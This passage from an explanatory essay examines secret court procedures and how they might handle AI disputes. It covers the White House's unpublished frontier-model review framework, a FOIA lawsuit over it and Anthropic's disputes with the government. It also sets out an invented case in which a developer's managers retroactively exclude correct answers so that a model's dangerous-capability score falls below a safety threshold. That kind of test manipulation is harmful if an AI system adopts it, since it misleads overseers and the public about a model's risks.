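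The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance, could not hear a claim about a hidden evaluation either, but its use of outside advisers is more relevant. Since 2015 it has had to keep a list of at least five cleared outsiders and appoint one when an application raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. It can also appoint technical experts. These advisers may argue for privacy and civil liberties, but they don't represent the person under surveillance.

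Official figures for 2017 show that the court received 1,614 applications. It granted 1,147 as submitted, modified 391, denied 50 in part and rejected 26 outright, or fewer than 2%. The low rejection rate could mean that the court is too compliant, or that the government withdraws weak applications before a ruling.

| Procedure | Who asks for secrecy | Who decides | What the excluded party learns | What the public sees | Appeal |
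|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK closed material procedure | A minister or a party; the court can also act alone | Judge | A gist, if the judge orders one | An open judgment | Ordinary appeal courts |
| Investigatory Powers Tribunal | Usually the agency concerned | Tribunal | Whether she won, with a summary if she did | Selected judgments and statistics | Court of Appeal or its Scottish equivalent, on an important point of law |
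| Classified Information Procedures Act | Usually prosecutors | Trial judge | A redacted document, summary or admission | Normally a public trial | Government immediately; defendant after conviction |
| State secrets privilege | Head of a federal department | Judge | Usually a general explanation of the claim | A ruling, sometimes redacted | Federal appeals court, usually after the case ends |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Government, in an application secret from the start | Judge of that court | Usually nothing, unless the government uses the evidence against her | Annual figures and declassified versions of significant rulings | Government can appeal to a special court; the target generally can't |

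### The unpublished rules for testing frontier models

Trump's June order also created a voluntary framework under which developers can let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The White House said it finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. It then decided to show the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

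The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. Nolan (2026) later wrote in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the process "may be" classified. When Axios raised the framework's unclassified status, an official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

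The White House had a better argument for keeping the tests themselves secret. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reported that they could contain classified information. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that detailed hacking benchmarks could show attackers how to measure and improve their own systems. A Semafor columnist added that early knowledge of a model's cyber capabilities is strategically valuable, but doubted that officials had much to hide yet, since nobody can certify an AI model as safe.

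The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, accepts that test details which could help attackers should stay secret, but sees no reason to hide the criteria or the definition of a covered model. According to sources quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. A definition that general seems unlikely to help an attacker. Cato also argues that evaluations are meant to reassure the public, which secret ones can't do, and that secrecy invites suspicion of political favouritism.

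Companies had a more practical objection. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that firms outside the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Smaller and open-source developers told Nolan they feared customers would prefer models the government had approved. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September a left-right coalition was asking for the framework to be published.

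*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling". He objected to rules that were both secret and voluntary. Under such rules, outsiders cannot find out whether a developer has agreed to follow them, let alone whether it has broken them.

The executive order creates no enforceable rights against the government, but the framework could still matter in a lawsuit. A developer accused of negligence could tell the court that its model had been through federal review, and the claimant would then need to know what officials had tested and found. Cato asks whether a developer that made a false safety claim could still be liable after receiving the government's approval. The order gives such a developer no immunity, but the claimant might need classified evidence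 to answer the developer's defence.

The public may learn less about the reviews in future. According to Gizmodo, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the administration had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to pause its public reports while agencies implemented the order.

### The lawsuit for the framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued four federal agencies on 1 September to enforce a Freedom of Information Act request. It filed the case in federal court in Washington (Berg, 2026, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). The group wanted the government's framework for reviewing frontier AI, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It argued that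 the executive branch was deciding, without oversight from Congress or the public, which products companies could release. It asked only for unclassified records.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October the government nevertheless withheld everything it had found, 30 records totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list:

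- The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government cites national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of its internal deliberations and legal advice.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, is the record that the government says covers its legal authority. It cites the same protection for deliberations and legal advice.
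- Another 28 records, mostly emails to AI companies, run to 46 pages and identify partners cleared for early access to a model. The government says it derived the names from companies' confidential customer lists.

The letter says disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The national security exemption covers only properly classified records, yet in August the White House official had discussed the framework as though it were unclassified. A senior official can sometimes classify a document after someone has requested it, so the framework could have been unclassified in August and lawfully withheld later. The judge would still want to know when and why it was classified.

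Freedom of information cases already use a mild form of closed procedure. The requester receives an index describing the records, and the judge can read the originals in private. The agency has to justify each exemption and release any part it can reasonably separate from the secrets. The government says no such part exists in any of the 60 pages. That claim is more plausible for a list of customers than for a definition that journalists have already described. In the documents it reviewed, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions.

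### Secret reasons in Anthropic's disputes with the government

On 12 June, the Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. According to S&P Global (2026), the company could not reliably separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone.

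Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the government had assessed the risks of spreading the models. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained about the models' safeguards, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said such letters need no formal approval from other departments. Representative Gregory Meeks objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but wanted a transparent process based on technical facts.

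The department lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on procedures for future models. If the company had sued instead, it would have faced a law that exempts export controls from most of the usual court review of agency decisions. It would probably have had to argue that the letter was unconstitutional or beyond the department's powers, without seeing the evidence behind it.

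A separate dispute, over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, did reach the courts. In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures against the company. Her ruling drew on officials' public statements and openly quoted Pentagon records, so it does not appear to have depended on classified evidence. Anthropic also went to the federal appeals court in Washington under a procurement law that lets the government show classified parts of its record to the judges alone. It is unclear whether the government did so, but if it did, Anthropic would have had no special advocate, because American law provides none for such a case.

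### A hypothetical closed hearing

The following case is invented. An evaluator at a developer's London office tests a new model with 120 biology questions that a government laboratory helped to write. The model answers 78 correctly, or 65%. The company's safety framework requires extra safeguards above 50%. Her managers exclude 40 of the correct answers as formatting errors, which leaves 38 out of 80, or 47.5%. They publish the lower figure and release the model.

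She objects in writing, and the developer dismisses her for copying a test log to her own laptop. She sues in the High Court for £2 million in lost shares, relying on a promise in her contract that staff will not suffer for raising safety concerns. A whistleblowing claim would instead go to an employment tribunal, which has separate rules for secret evidence.

The science minister asks for a closed material procedure covering the whole test report. The judge agrees that the questions and the model's answers could help someone make a pathogen. She refuses to close the managers' emails about the score, because disclosing them would cause embarrassment but would not endanger national security.

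The Attorney General appoints a special advocate. Before the advocate opens the secret file, the evaluator explains how the scoring works and tells him to look for changes made after the test. The advocate then asks for a biologist who has worked for neither the developer nor the laboratory. Finding one and getting her cleared takes four months. She reads the 40 excluded answers and concludes that 37 had no formatting error.

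The minister offers the evaluator a one-sentence gist saying that the developer revised its scoring. The special advocate argues that the evaluator can't respond to something so vague. The judge orders a fuller gist: the developer excluded 40 answers, the score fell below the threshold, and the company says it was applying an existing rule. The evaluator replies that the rule didn't exist on the day of the test. The special advocate checks the file's edit history and finds that a manager added the rule two days after the test.

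The open judgment finds that the developer changed the scoring after the test and dismissed the evaluator for objecting. It gives both scores and awards her £2 million. The closed judgment discusses the questions and answers. The open judgment says the closed one exists, so readers know part of the reasoning is missing.

The 2013 act sets no date for opening a closed judgment. The judge directs the government to return to court in two years, or sooner if the laboratory retires the test questions. She can then release passages about the scoring that are sensitive only while the test is in use. Anything that would help someone make a pathogen stays closed.

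If she had brought a similar claim in the United States, the government could have tried to keep the answers out of evidence by invoking the state secrets privilege. She might still have won with the emails alone. But if the developer had persuaded the judge that it couldn't defend its scoring without discussing the answers, the judge might have dismissed her case.

### Whether a closed hearing can be fair

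The evaluator in this example was lucky that the closed evidence supported her. Suppose the file had contained a log that appeared to show her sending the test questions to a foreign company. She might have had an innocent explanation, such as a shared account, but nobody could have asked her for it without revealing the log. A special advocate can challenge weak evidence but can't supply facts that only the client knows. In *Al Rawi*, Lord Kerr warned that evidence "insulated from challenge may positively mislead".

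Supporters of closed hearings answer that the alternative may be no trial at all. If a judge excludes the secret evidence, a claimant who needs it will probably lose, and a defendant who needs it may have to settle a claim it could have defeated. This is a good reason to use a closed hearing when the evidence helps the excluded party or when both sides need it, but a much weaker one when one side wants to use the evidence against someone who can't see it. Extending the guarantee in *AF (No 3)* to claims over lost jobs would reduce the unfairness, though the government might then settle more cases to protect its secrets.

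Technical evidence makes an excluded party more dependent on experts. Independent specialists are already hard to find for an ordinary AI case, and most people with security clearance work for governments or their contractors. British rules let special advocates call witnesses, but this helps little if they can't find a qualified one. A partial remedy could draw on the American surveillance court's use of advisers. A court could keep a list of cleared AI and biology specialists and pay them itself, so they would not depend on either side for work.

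Better records would also leave less for a closed hearing to decide. Bucknall and colleagues propose giving each version of a model an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how the model works. With a record of these identifiers, a court could establish openly whether the developer had released the same version that failed the test, and would need to keep only the dangerous answers secret.

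The accident report in *Reynolds* shows that secrecy can hide ordinary negligence for decades. The Supreme Court made this more likely by deciding not to read the report. A closed material procedure corrects that part of the problem because the judge and a special advocate read the evidence. The procedure doesn't fully protect the public, since journalists and later claimants can't see a closed judgment. A judge could add protection by stating any finding of misconduct in the open judgment, sending the closed one to the relevant regulator, and setting a date to reconsider what remains secret.

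### Whether AI needs its own tribunal

No closed tribunal specifically for AI appears to exist in the United States, the UK, Australia or the EU. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not create one. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework, according to Nolan. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan wants oversight to happen where people can see and question it, not inside the national security agencies.

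A specialist tribunal could develop technical knowledge and have secure computers ready before a case began. But it could also come to depend on the few developers and agencies that appeared before it, and might treat secrecy as normal. It would probably hear few cases, since applications for the High Court's procedure were rare in its first two years. Giving existing courts cleared experts and a secure place to examine models would be cheaper, and most of each AI case could still be heard in public.
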